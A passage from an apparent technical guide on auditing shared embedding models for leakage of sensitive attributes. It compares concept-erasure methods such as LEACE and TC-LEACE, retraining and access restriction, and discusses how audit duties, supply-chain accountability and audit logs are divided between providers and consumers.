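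A cache that takes 24 hours to fill will mix old and new vectors for most of a day after a release unless the provider writes the new ones to a separate table. With separate tables, the new encoder can run on live histories while every consumer still reads the old vectors. Anthropic tested its probe system this way for a month, running it on real traffic without acting on the results. Running two versions of a large encoder takes a lot of hardware. TokenMinds uses 481 chips to serve one version, so two would need nearly a thousand. But the auditor gets old and new vectors for the same people on the same day, and a consumer that finds a fault after switching can go back to old vectors that are still fresh.

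## Removing or restricting a feature

When an audit finds that an embedding reveals information a consumer should not have, the provider can retrain the encoder, transform the embeddings for everyone, issue a separate version to each consumer, restrict access, or accept the finding and document it.

The choice is hardest when consumers have conflicting needs. Suppose a hospital team uses shared X-ray embeddings to check whether chest tubes are in the right place. The team needs the information about tubes, but an outside company that uses the same embeddings to detect collapsed lungs must not have it.

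| Option | Hospital team | Outside company | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the encoder | Loses the information | Can't read it, if the training worked | A training run, a full audit and new heads for all consumers |
| Transform all embeddings | Loses some or all of it | Can't read it with the kinds of reader the method covers | A small calculation per vector, and retesting of every head |
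| Separate versions | Keeps it | Can't read it with those readers, unless it obtains another version | A transformation and an audit for each version |
| Restrict access | Keeps it | Gets less, such as scores instead of vectors | Running the company's head on its behalf |
| Accept and document | Keeps it | Has it, with only a promise not to use it | Little at first, but the exposure remains |

Transforming the embeddings takes far less computing than retraining the encoder, but a provider can easily conclude that it has worked when it hasn't.

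### How LEACE works

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that classifiers can no longer detect one attribute, while altering little else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, prevents linear classifiers from detecting the attribute.

The provider starts with a sample of embeddings for which it knows the attribute. Let μ be the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the notation of He and colleagues, LEACE replaces each embedding E with

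r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

Working from right to left, LEACE subtracts the average, then multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part along the one direction linked to the attribute. Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale, and LEACE subtracts the result from E.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula simplifies to

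r(E) = E − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(E − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the average embedding of people with the attribute minus the average for everyone else. The fraction is a single number, so each embedding moves along the line between the two averages. The provider can calculate it without knowing a new person's attribute. Afterwards both groups have the same average, μ. Of all the transformations of this linear type that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

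If two groups have the same average embedding, any weighted sum of the embedding's numbers also has the same average in both. LEACE's guarantee is based on this fact. For any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, no linear model can predict the group with a lower expected loss than giving everyone the same answer.

The guarantee is exact only on the data the provider used to fit the transformation. For new people, the estimates of μ, δ and Σ are slightly wrong, so some linear signal remains. Its squared size grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as the sample gets larger. The guarantee doesn't cover MLPs or other nonlinear readers.

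### Ten invented patients

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a normal one, and the second is 1 for a patient with a chest tube and −1 for a patient without one.

| Patients | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 collapsed, tube | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| 1 collapsed, no tube | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| 1 normal, tube | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
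| 4 normal, no tube | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

Four of the five patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with one of the five without, so the association β between task and attribute is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Here the LEACE formula gives (e₁ − 0.6e₂, 0).

After LEACE, the first number averages zero among tube patients, because (4 × 0.4 − 1.6) / 5 = 0, and it also averages zero among the rest. A logistic regression fitted to these ten patients can do no better than give everyone the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5. But among the patients with collapsed lungs, those with a tube have 0.4 and the one without has 1.6, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use this number to tell perfectly which patients have a tube.

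The company's task has also become harder. The two largest groups, treated collapsed lungs and untreated normal ones, were originally 2 apart on the first number. They are now 0.8 apart, and the noise in real embeddings would make them overlap.

### Why erasure conflicts with the task

Both problems follow from the aim of making the group averages equal. Suppose a linear score detects collapsed lungs and reveals nothing more about tubes. Its average is then g₁ for collapsed lungs and g₀ for normal ones, whether or not the patient has a tube. Because more of the tube patients have collapsed lungs, the average score of tube patients exceeds that of the others by

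β × (g₁ − g₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. If β isn't zero, g₁ must then equal g₀, and the score can't detect collapsed lungs. So any linear score that still detects them after LEACE must differ between patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube.

He and colleagues show that the conflict also affects SPLINCE, a more careful variant designed to preserve the embedding's linear relationship with the task. It even affects a perfect eraser, which makes the embedding statistically independent of the attribute. If such an embedding still contains information about an associated task, it must reveal the attribute to someone who knows the task label.

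A provider can estimate the cost to linear heads before erasing anything. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart, both among patients with tubes and among those without. Now compare sick patients who have a tube with healthy patients who don't. After LEACE, the AUROC for these pairs is

Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With Δ = 1.7 and no association, the AUROC is 0.89. With the β of 0.77 in CANDID-PTX, it falls to 0.61.

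Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), He and colleagues' alternative, changes the aim. Instead of equalising the averages over all patients, it equalises them among patients with collapsed lungs and, separately, among patients without. The provider works out the direction linked to tubes within each diagnosis, which gives at most two directions, and replaces P with a projection P_C onto both:

r_TC(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) P_C Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

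For the ten patients this gives (e₁, 0.6e₁), which depends only on the diagnosis. A reader can still guess with an AUROC of 0.8 who has a tube, but this is no better than the imputation ceiling. The provider needs both labels to fit the transformation, but can then apply it to new patients without knowing either.

### Chest tubes after erasure

He and colleagues tested both methods on RAD-DINO embeddings of the CANDID-PTX X-rays. They fitted the transformations on one set of patients, trained attackers on the transformed embeddings of another set, and tested the attackers on a third. The figures below are AUROCs. The last two rows compare each kind of collapsed lung with X-rays that show neither a collapse nor a tube. The figures for treated lungs combine two values from the paper.

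| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tubes from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Treated collapsed lungs, linear probe | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
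| Untreated collapsed lungs, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

LEACE passed two common audits but left about 73% of the original conditional leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5. A linear probe for tubes, trained and tested on the fitting data, scored exactly 0.5 every time, as LEACE guarantees. The best attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, so a provider could wrongly conclude that the embedding adds nothing to the diagnosis. The conditional AUROC was still 0.771, with an interval of 0.744 to 0.797.

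LEACE made consumers with linear heads worse at detecting collapsed lungs, mostly treated ones. In the original embeddings, treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones, probably because the head could use the tube as a clue. After LEACE they were much harder to detect. The measured loss on pairs of patients who differ in tube status was 0.128, compared with 0.146 predicted from the original embeddings. An MLP lost only 0.021 in total, so LEACE had mostly hidden the information from linear heads without removing it.

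TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the linear probe's loss while leaving about the same conditional leakage (the difference in conditional AUROC was −0.004, with an interval of −0.021 to 0.014). Linear heads also did better on X-rays without a tube, so the improvement didn't come only from restoring a shortcut. But an auditor who looked only at the first row of the table would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as leakier.

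Neither method makes these embeddings safe against an MLP. Both worked better when He and colleagues fitted the transformation on the embeddings it was meant to protect, which lowered an MLP's conditional AUROC to 0.740 with LEACE and 0.655 with TC-LEACE. This analysis is exploratory because they ran it after the main experiment, but it suggests that a hospital releasing a fixed collection should fit TC-LEACE on that collection if it has both labels for the data. A live service can't do this for people whose data it doesn't have yet.

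Post-hoc orthogonalisation, another published method, made the leak worse. It uses each patient's known attribute to subtract the difference between the group averages. Part of this difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it moves tube patients away from other patients with the same diagnosis. An MLP's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

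### Eighty-five pairs of attributes

CANDID-PTX gives only one value of β, so He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA's celebrity photographs. They used 85 pairs of visible attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the attribute to erase, and |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684. They developed their hypotheses on a fifth of the celebrities and held out the rest until the main experiment.

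LEACE was even less effective against nonlinear readers here. Across four encoders, the average conditional AUROC after erasure ranged from 0.860 to 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage remained. Held-out linear attackers without the task label scored only 0.538 to 0.554, so an auditor who tried only linear readers would have thought the erasure was nearly complete.

He and colleagues predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear probe's loss on pairs of people who differ in the erased attribute, but this hypothesis failed. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.039 for the four encoders. However, correcting for the greater chance of a false positive across the twelve planned tests raised these p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 limit set in advance. The part of the hypothesis about leakage held, because conditional AUROC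 was slightly lower with TC-LEACE than with LEACE.

TC-LEACE helped more when the task and attribute were more strongly associated. In the third of pairs with the strongest association (|β| above 0.11), it removed about two thirds of this loss. In the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. He and colleagues didn't set out to test these thirds separately, but the pattern fits the theory and the much larger benefit on CANDID-PTX. A provider has little reason to prefer TC-LEACE for linear heads when the task and attribute are almost unrelated.

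The evidence for a realistic medical release still comes from one attribute, one task and one hospital. Among patients without a collapsed lung, TC-LEACE had only about 100 tube images to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from. The study covers only yes-or-no labels and offers no nonlinear method that erases within each task label.

### Separate versions for separate consumers

TC-LEACE is made for one task at a time, so a provider needs a separate version for each consumer's task. The version made for collapsed lungs, for example, keeps the link between tubes and collapsed lungs by design. If a third consumer used that version to detect broken ribs, it could learn much more about tubes than it could from its own task label.

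Making the versions takes little computing. For an embedding of 256 numbers, removing one direction takes about 512 multiply-adds, and removing two takes about 1,024. The provider can do this whenever a consumer reads a vector, or store each version, which takes another terabyte for a billion users. Auditing the versions and keeping them separate takes more work than making them.

Combining two versions of the same person's embedding can reveal information that was removed from both. In the ten-patient example, suppose one company receives the LEACE version and another receives the TC-LEACE version. A patient's first number is 0.4 in the LEACE version and 1 in the TC-LEACE version. The LEACE number is e₁ − 0.6e₂ and the TC-LEACE number is e₁, so if the companies share their numbers, they can calculate that e₂ = (1 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1, which means the patient has a tube.

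The same can happen with real embeddings. If two versions have no removed direction in common, someone with both can recover the whole original embedding, apart from rounding error. They would need to know the transformations or have enough original embeddings to learn them. Giving each consumer different patient IDs may not prevent this, because someone can match similar vectors without IDs. The provider therefore has to control who can obtain which version, and delete or recall any untransformed vectors that a restricted consumer already holds.

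A provider could also adjust an SAE's latents and use its decoder to produce new embeddings. Ahmadov and Mansoury (*Opening the Black Box*, 2025) did this to stop a recommender from favouring popular items. They made artificial users who liked only popular or only unpopular items and found the latents that differed most between the two groups. They then turned down the latents for popular items and turned up those for unpopular items. On MovieLens, the share of recommendations that were unpopular items rose from 49% to 62%, while a ranking score fell from 0.117 to 0.111.

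The test measured the system's recommendations and didn't check what someone could find in the embeddings. Popularity also isn't a personal attribute. The method may help a provider change a recommender's behaviour, but the provider would have to probe the adjusted embeddings before using it to protect privacy.

### Training an encoder to hide an attribute

Retraining can change nonlinear patterns that LEACE does not change. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) retrained an encoder for tables, such as a bank's customer records. The encoder receives a context, which is a set of rows with known answers, and predicts the answers for new rows without further training.

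Their model, FairTFM, has one head that predicts the answer and another that predicts a sensitive attribute. During training, the attribute head learns to predict the attribute as well as it can. A layer between this head and the encoder reverses the training signal, so the encoder learns to make the attribute harder to predict. In effect, the encoder minimises

(error in predicting the answer) − λ × (error in predicting the attribute)

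while the attribute head tries to reduce its own error. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute.

Real tables rarely come with labelled sensitive attributes, so Kenfack and colleagues trained their model on 300,000 artificial tables and treated a random column in each as the sensitive one. A consumer of the trained model marks, in its context rows, the attribute to suppress. The consumer doesn't need to supply that attribute for the new rows.

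On an income-prediction task with census data from Alabama, probes of the embeddings predicted gender, race and age with an average AUROC of 0.746 for an ordinary encoder of the same design and 0.542 for FairTFM at λ = 25. The probe is labeled linear in the paper's table but is described in the text as XGBoost, which combines decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. A provider should therefore repeat the test with its own strong probes.

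The effect on tasks depends on λ. At λ = 0.7, a probe for income scored 0.805, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary encoder. Raising λ from 0.7 to 25 lowered average accuracy across 120 census tasks from 0.729 to 0.688 and narrowed the gap between groups in how often the model gave a positive prediction from 0.077 to 0.059. TabPFNv2.5, a standard model for tables, had an accuracy of 0.770 and a gap of 0.121, but it is a different and stronger model, so the training method doesn't explain the whole difference.

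Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that reveals nothing about the attribute among people with the same answer, but their attribute head isn't given the answer. Training therefore pushes towards removing the attribute overall, which creates the same conflict as LEACE when the task and attribute are associated. The score of 0.542 also isn't conditioned on the answer, so a provider would need to measure conditional AUROC before relying on it.

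Unlike ordinary retraining, this design lets one encoder produce embeddings with the tube information for the hospital team and without it for the company, if the provider marks the tubes as sensitive in the company's context. The provider would have to do the marking because a consumer that wanted the attribute could leave it unmarked. Kenfack and colleagues tested the idea only on tabular data, so an X-ray encoder would need its own training method.

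### Training away scanners and stains

Scanner information in pathology encoders is a more favourable case for removal. Consumers rarely need to know which scanner produced an image, and a laboratory can scan the same tissue on several machines. The encoder can then learn from pairs of images of the same tissue from different scanners.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders to ignore differences in scanning and staining (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*). PathoROB's robustness index rose for all ten, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node images clustered by medical centre rather than by the presence of cancer. Afterwards, they clustered by the presence of cancer and hardly at all by centre, even though the fine-tuning had not included any of those centres.

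Performance on other tasks also improved. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. But H0-mini did slightly worse on a set of image-patch tasks, and GenBio-PathFM did very slightly worse on gene activity. Phikon's index for the lymph-node images rose from 0.011 to only 0.244.

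Filiot and colleagues also looked at whether changing the finished embeddings would have been enough. In a simple plot, changing the scanner seemed to shift all the embeddings by about the same amount, which a provider could subtract. But fine-tuning improved how well the encoder matched the same tissue across scanners in its middle layers as well as its last one. They conclude that changing the embeddings can remove only part of the scanner effect. This is plausible, but they didn't compare fine-tuning with a method such as LEACE in the layer-by-layer test.

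Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv released two of the ten retrained encoders. Their preprint still had no method section in September 2026, so other providers can't repeat the procedure, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, which offers an open alternative called SPECTRA.

SPECTRA trains on tissue that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. At each step, it takes 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each image from the first combination, the encoder has to pick out the same location among the 900 images from the second. A simplified version of the loss is

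L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the matching image, the sum covers all 900 candidates, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss falls when the matching image is much more similar than the others. All the candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner doesn't help.

The training changes only small added components, which make up less than 5% of the encoder's weights. The robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366 across the seven encoders, but several became less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. The researchers used the index to decide which version of each encoder to keep, so it isn't an independent check.

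A better check used stains and scanners that were not in the training data. The share of images correctly matched across scanners rose from 75–98% to more than 99%, and across stains it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue had appeared in training, so this shows that the method works for new stains and scanners, but not necessarily for new tissue.

Neither study shows that a probe can no longer identify the hospital. A probe can still identify it from encoders that score well on the index, as happened with Virchow2. Retraining of this kind is good evidence that the shortcut risk is smaller, but a provider that wants to hide the hospital still needs to run the probes.

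The approach is also hard to extend to personal attributes such as sex, because nobody can produce matching images that differ only in those.

### When to restrict access or accept the finding

He and colleagues recommend access restrictions and data use agreements when a nonlinear attacker is a realistic threat. The strictest arrangement short of refusing access is for the provider to run the consumer's head itself and return only the scores.

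Scores can still reveal an attribute. On the original CANDID-PTX embeddings, the linear probe's score for collapsed lungs also ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.909, slightly above the imputation ceiling. Returning only a yes-or-no diagnosis would reveal less, but the consumer could no longer choose its own threshold and would have to ask the provider whenever it wanted to train a head for a new task.

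Accepting the finding is reasonable if strong probes find nothing beyond what the consumer's task label reveals, or if the consumer has a good reason to use the attribute. It may also be reasonable if the attribute is harmless and would be hard to remove. The record should include the attribute, the encoder version, the consumers affected, the AUROCs and the person who made the decision. It should also list what would reopen the decision, such as a new consumer or a new encoder.

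### A decision procedure

1. Calculate the conditional AUROC for each consumer with linear and nonlinear probes, and look at each label group separately. If the results are close to chance with narrow intervals, accept and document the finding. Repeat this test when the encoder or the consumer's task changes.
2. If the embedding does reveal more than the label, ask which consumers need the attribute. If some do and others must not have it, rule out any change that removes it for everyone.
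3. If nobody needs the attribute and the provider can vary it while keeping the rest of the input the same, as with scanners, fine-tune the encoder. Then repeat the full audit, including new SAEs, the trigger scan and the downstream tests. Judge the result with at least one measure that played no part in training or in choosing the final version.
4. If the provider can't vary the attribute but can afford to retrain, consider adversarial training. Repeat the full audit here too, with newly trained nonlinear probes, and check conditional AUROC before comparing task performance.
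5. If retraining isn't practical, estimate the loss from LEACE using β and the original embeddings. Use TC-LEACE when the task and attribute are strongly associated, with a separate version for each task. Repeat the linear and nonlinear probes on people who were not in the fitting data, then measure each head's error rates by group at its actual threshold.
6. If consumers receive different versions, run those tests on each version and on any combination that one party could obtain. Replay a sample of served vectors to confirm that each consumer receives the right one.
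7. If a nonlinear probe still finds a serious attribute, restrict access. Repeat the probes on everything the consumer continues to receive, including scores, and check that it can no longer obtain the old vectors.
8. If the provider decides to accept a remaining leak, run the downstream tests to see whether the consumer's head uses the attribute and who bears the errors. Repeat them whenever the consumer retrains its head.

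## Dividing inspection between the provider and its consumers

A single auditor rarely has everything needed for these steps. Calculating a conditional AUROC, for example, requires embeddings, task labels and attribute labels for the same people. Often the provider has the embeddings, the consumer has the task labels, and nobody has the attribute labels.

### Who holds what

The table describes the usual case, in which a provider computes embeddings and sends them to other teams or companies.

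| Item | Usual holder | Common exception |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Provider | A hospital that runs the encoder on its own premises has a copy |
| Encoder's training data | Provider | A provider that started from somebody else's encoder may have only part of it |
| Raw inputs | Provider | A hospital that computes its own embeddings keeps the images |
| Attribute labels | Often nobody | A hospital may have them in patient records, or a provider may survey some of its users |
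| Task labels | Consumer | Teams in one company may share them |
| Heads, thresholds and live decisions | Consumer | A provider that runs the head for a consumer has them too |
| Complaints | Consumer | People may complain to the provider if they know that it supplies the embedding |

Most of the exceptions depend on how the provider releases the encoder. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly suggests that policymakers consider how developers release AI systems when allocating responsibility for harms along a supply chain.

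These holdings determine who can make each check.

| Who can make it | Check | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider only | Trigger scan of the encoder | Weights |
| Provider only | Replay of served vectors | Stored inputs and the encoder version that processed them |
| Provider only | Naming SAE latents | Histories of the people who activate them |
| Provider only | Checking what combined versions reveal | A list of who receives which version |
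| Consumer only | Testing whether a head uses an attribute | The head, plus altered vectors from the provider |
| Consumer only | Comparing errors between groups | Live threshold, true outcomes and attribute labels |
| Both | Conditional AUROC and fitting TC-LEACE | Embeddings, task labels and attribute labels for the same people |
| Both | Tracing a complaint to its cause | The consumer's decision and the provider's input |

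The table omits ordinary probes because anyone with vectors and attribute labels can train one. In practice, who trains one depends on who can get the labels. A fraud team has no good reason to ask customers whether they have just had a baby, but a provider can survey one panel of volunteers and use their answers for every consumer.

The joint checks require someone to share labels. It is usually safer for the consumer to send its task labels for the panel members than for the provider to send out the members' answers. The provider or an auditor then learns, for example, which volunteers applied for a job, but the job site doesn't receive a list of new parents.

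### Three ways to divide the work

**The provider certifies the embedding once.** The provider has the weights, the inputs and the most users, so it can make most of the encoder checks itself and test rare attributes more precisely than a small consumer can. If an embedding reveals nothing about an attribute, and people without the attribute greatly outnumber those with it, the standard error of a probe's AUROC is about

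√(1 / 12n)

where n is the number of test cases with the attribute. With 20 cases, the 95% margin is about ±0.13, so a small consumer could easily miss a leak with a true AUROC of 0.6. With 200 cases, the margin is about ±0.04.

A general certificate can miss a leak that depends on the task. In He and colleagues' coin-flip example, only someone with the task label could work out the attribute. The certificate also can't cover heads that consumers haven't built yet. A provider that sells embeddings also has a financial interest in certifying them.

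**Every consumer inspects for itself.** Each consumer knows its own task, threshold and customers, and an error in one consumer's audit doesn't mislead the rest. But at the earlier estimate of 1,700 hours of labelling for a rare attribute, ten consumers working separately will spend 17,000 hours and create ten collections of sensitive labels where one would be enough. They still can't scan the weights for a trigger, and the smallest will have too few cases to learn much.

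**A central team inspects with data from both sides.** It can calculate conditional AUROC for every consumer from one panel and check whether several heads fail the same people. But it also holds a very sensitive collection of data, and it can become a bottleneck when every retrained head needs a test. Outside companies may refuse to share their heads or outcomes with it.

The typical problem with having one team audit the embeddings is that consumers assume it has already checked their systems. If the team has audited five of eight consumers, the other three may launch without asking because they know the company audits its embeddings. To prevent this, the team can publish a list of the heads and encoder versions it has tested, and treat anything not on the list as unaudited.

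A mixture works better than any of these alone. The provider should make the encoder checks, each consumer should test its own head, and a small central team should run the panel, combine the labels and keep the list. When the consumers are outside companies, an independent auditor can do the central team's job.

### How developers see their own responsibility

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

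One engineer built translation demonstrations from an open-source framework and existing models. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had made it. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A provider that adapts somebody else's encoder is in a similar position, and could hold the encoder's makers and its own consumers responsible without testing anything itself.

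The problem also arises within companies. A researcher who talked to customers told Widder and Nafus that engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although he might have had more to contribute. Another participant struggled with privacy questions about how the company secured its storage, because the IT staff handled that. A central team that sends every consumer the same form may therefore get answers from people who don't have the information.

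Access to raw data can change what people notice. A client asked one participant's team to build what it called object tracking. The participant looked through the training videos and realised that the system would monitor garment workers, who were at work from six in the morning until nine at night. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person on the team to inspect the data. A consumer that receives only vectors has no such videos to inspect.

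Some participants thought growth would make oversight harder. One knew all his current clients but doubted he could keep track of 10,000. Another preferred to release software to people who had registered an email address, so his company could contact them. A provider needs a similar list to warn consumers about a change to the encoder.

The interviews show that capable developers can give sincere reasons for leaving a check to someone else. They can't show how often teams skip one, because the sample was small and the researchers recruited some participants through existing contacts.

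*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began or who could fix it. Keeping everything inside one company doesn't remove the risk. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI, including responsibility spread across teams in one organisation and gaps between organisations.

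### How far each party can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation doesn't know who else is involved. It generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. A provider may know that an advertising company receives its embeddings, but not which employers or lenders buy that company's scores.

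Cobbe and colleagues also argue that in many cases no single party knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. Customers may be unable to repeat an assessment when the provider updates a model. The argument is based on how cloud services work, and no survey measures how common the problem is. It applies most strongly to outside consumers. Meta's ranking teams work for the same company as the team that builds Mosaic, so Meta could give an auditor access to both.

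Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a user may not know about risks created by its suppliers. The suppliers may keep the information confidential, they may not know they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when separately built parts work together, as in the coin-flip example. The paper is about AI systems that act on their own, but these reasons don't depend on autonomy. Reed, Austria and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated user and give other parties duties that match their contribution, knowledge and control.

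*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) maps who supplies whom as a network, with arrows from each model or dataset to whatever others build from it. It points out that a supplier can make a change that no adjustment further along the chain can reverse. For example, if a provider drops the number that records collapsed lungs from an X-ray embedding, no new head can recover it. The paper also shows that explanations of a model's output become less accurate as the chain gets longer or wider. Audit findings may also lose accuracy if each company shortens them before passing them on, so a consumer should receive the original record.

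*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest map so far, with links between about 9,700 organisations extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The search started from 36 large model providers, and public documents leave out private deals, so the map could easily miss one ordinary company supplying embeddings to another. Because it maps organisations, it would not normally show one team supplying another within the same company. The provider therefore has to keep its own register of consumers.

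### What open-source projects document

Consumers that download an encoder often depend on its public documentation. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 usable projects on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 15.9% documented an evaluation, and only 2.2%, roughly 10,000 projects, documented risks.

They then studied 7,902 projects that had enough information and met two common definitions of open source. Projects that reported an evaluation were much more likely to also document risks, after the researchers controlled for factors such as the project's age and popularity. But among 789 models on a public language model leaderboard, higher scorers were less likely to describe their risks and limitations. A consumer that picks the top performer may therefore get less warning of its faults.

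Missing documentation doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Many projects on the site are amateur work, and probably few were encoders that many organisations share. Still, a consumer of a public encoder shouldn't assume that its developers have checked whether it encodes sensitive attributes.

### What formal models predict

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how one provider of a language model and several identical firms share the work of making a system safer. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety. The firms then negotiate fees with it, choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. In the main version of the economic model, only the firms pay for accidents.

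A firm's total level of safety is

T = k + n^ρ

where k is the firm's own effort and n is the provider's, including one unit for the safety the model starts with. Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, each extra unit of the provider's effort adds less than the one before. The firm chooses k to minimise

Ab / T^β + λk

Here b measures the cost of too little safety work, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, β sets how quickly extra effort reduces accidents, and λ is the price of a unit of the firm's effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives the total the firm wants:

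T* = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm supplies whatever part of T* the provider does not. If T* is 10 and the provider contributes an effective 6, the firm adds 4. The firm adds 2 if the provider contributes 8, and nothing if the provider contributes 12. More work by the provider therefore reduces the firm's effort but never the total.

The provider may still do too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose there are eight firms, a unit of effort costs each of them twice what it costs the provider, ρ is 0.5, and the provider's bargaining power entitles it to half the gains under a subscription fee. In Tsoy's equations, industry profits are then highest when the provider puts in 64 units of effort, but it chooses 16. Its effective contribution is 4 instead of 8, so each firm has to add 6 units instead of 2. Measured in the provider's unit cost, the provider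 saves 48 and the firms together spend an extra 64. The industry therefore spends 16 more for the same level of safety, because the firms duplicate each other's work.

The firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately. Consumers of a shared embedding could avoid this problem by paying into a common fund for the panel.

The model only partly fits shared embeddings. It treats the two kinds of effort as interchangeable, which is reasonable for labelling a panel but not for a trigger scan. If the provider skips the scan, a consumer without the weights cannot make up for it, however much it spends. The model also assumes that accidents cost the firms money. People seldom find out that a vector revealed their pregnancy, so a firm may bear little of the cost. With β = 1, T* is proportional to the square root of b, so a firm that bears a quarter of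 the cost will aim for half the level of safety.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes regulators can enforce rules perfectly. Under those assumptions, a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers the total level of safety, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a different conclusion with a simpler model, in which the costs of effort are quadratic. In this model, a weak minimum standard can make the product less safe than having no standard. Other standards leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to keep its promise, and getting the full gains requires rules for both. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost formula and its lack of competition and bargaining. We can't tell from these models whether a light duty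 on one party would help in a particular case, but the second gives a good reason to be wary of regulating only one.

### What an audit record should contain

A consumer can't tell from the word "audited" which tests it still has to run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that links technical events, such as training and deployment, to the people who approved them. The log includes waivers, which allow exceptions to normal controls, and attestations, signed statements about matters such as where data came from. A version for shared embeddings could contain the following.

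| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Encoder version and hash, layer, vector length, number format and refresh interval |
| Origins | Starting weights, sources and dates of training data |
| Attribute tests | Who was on the panel, number of cases, types of probe, AUROCs with intervals, results of controls |
| Other tests | Method, date and result of any SAE search, trigger scan and replay |
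| Gaps | Attributes and groups that nobody tested, and checks left to the consumer |
| Decisions | Who approved the embedding, for which uses, and any waivers with their end dates |
| Changes | Differences from the last audited version, and which tests to repeat |
| Contacts | Who answers questions and who investigates complaints |

The list of gaps deserves as much care as the results. Without it, a consumer may read silence about an attribute as a pass.

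The provider can't send everything, because panel members' answers and any named SAE dictionary have to stay private. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sending a summary with a signed pointer to the full entry. For example, the consumer gets the AUROC and its interval, while an authorised auditor can open the underlying results. Both parties should use the same identifiers for models and deployments so that an auditor can match their logs.

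Each entry in the log also includes a hash calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the hashes from that entry onward, so each consumer should keep a copy of the latest hash it received. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend signatures or an outside timestamping service.

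They have built a small working version, but they don't report testing whether it helps organisations find or prevent harm. The log also records the order of events but not their causes, so if complaints rise after an encoder update, an investigator still has to find out whether the update caused them.

### A hypothetical case of recent parenthood

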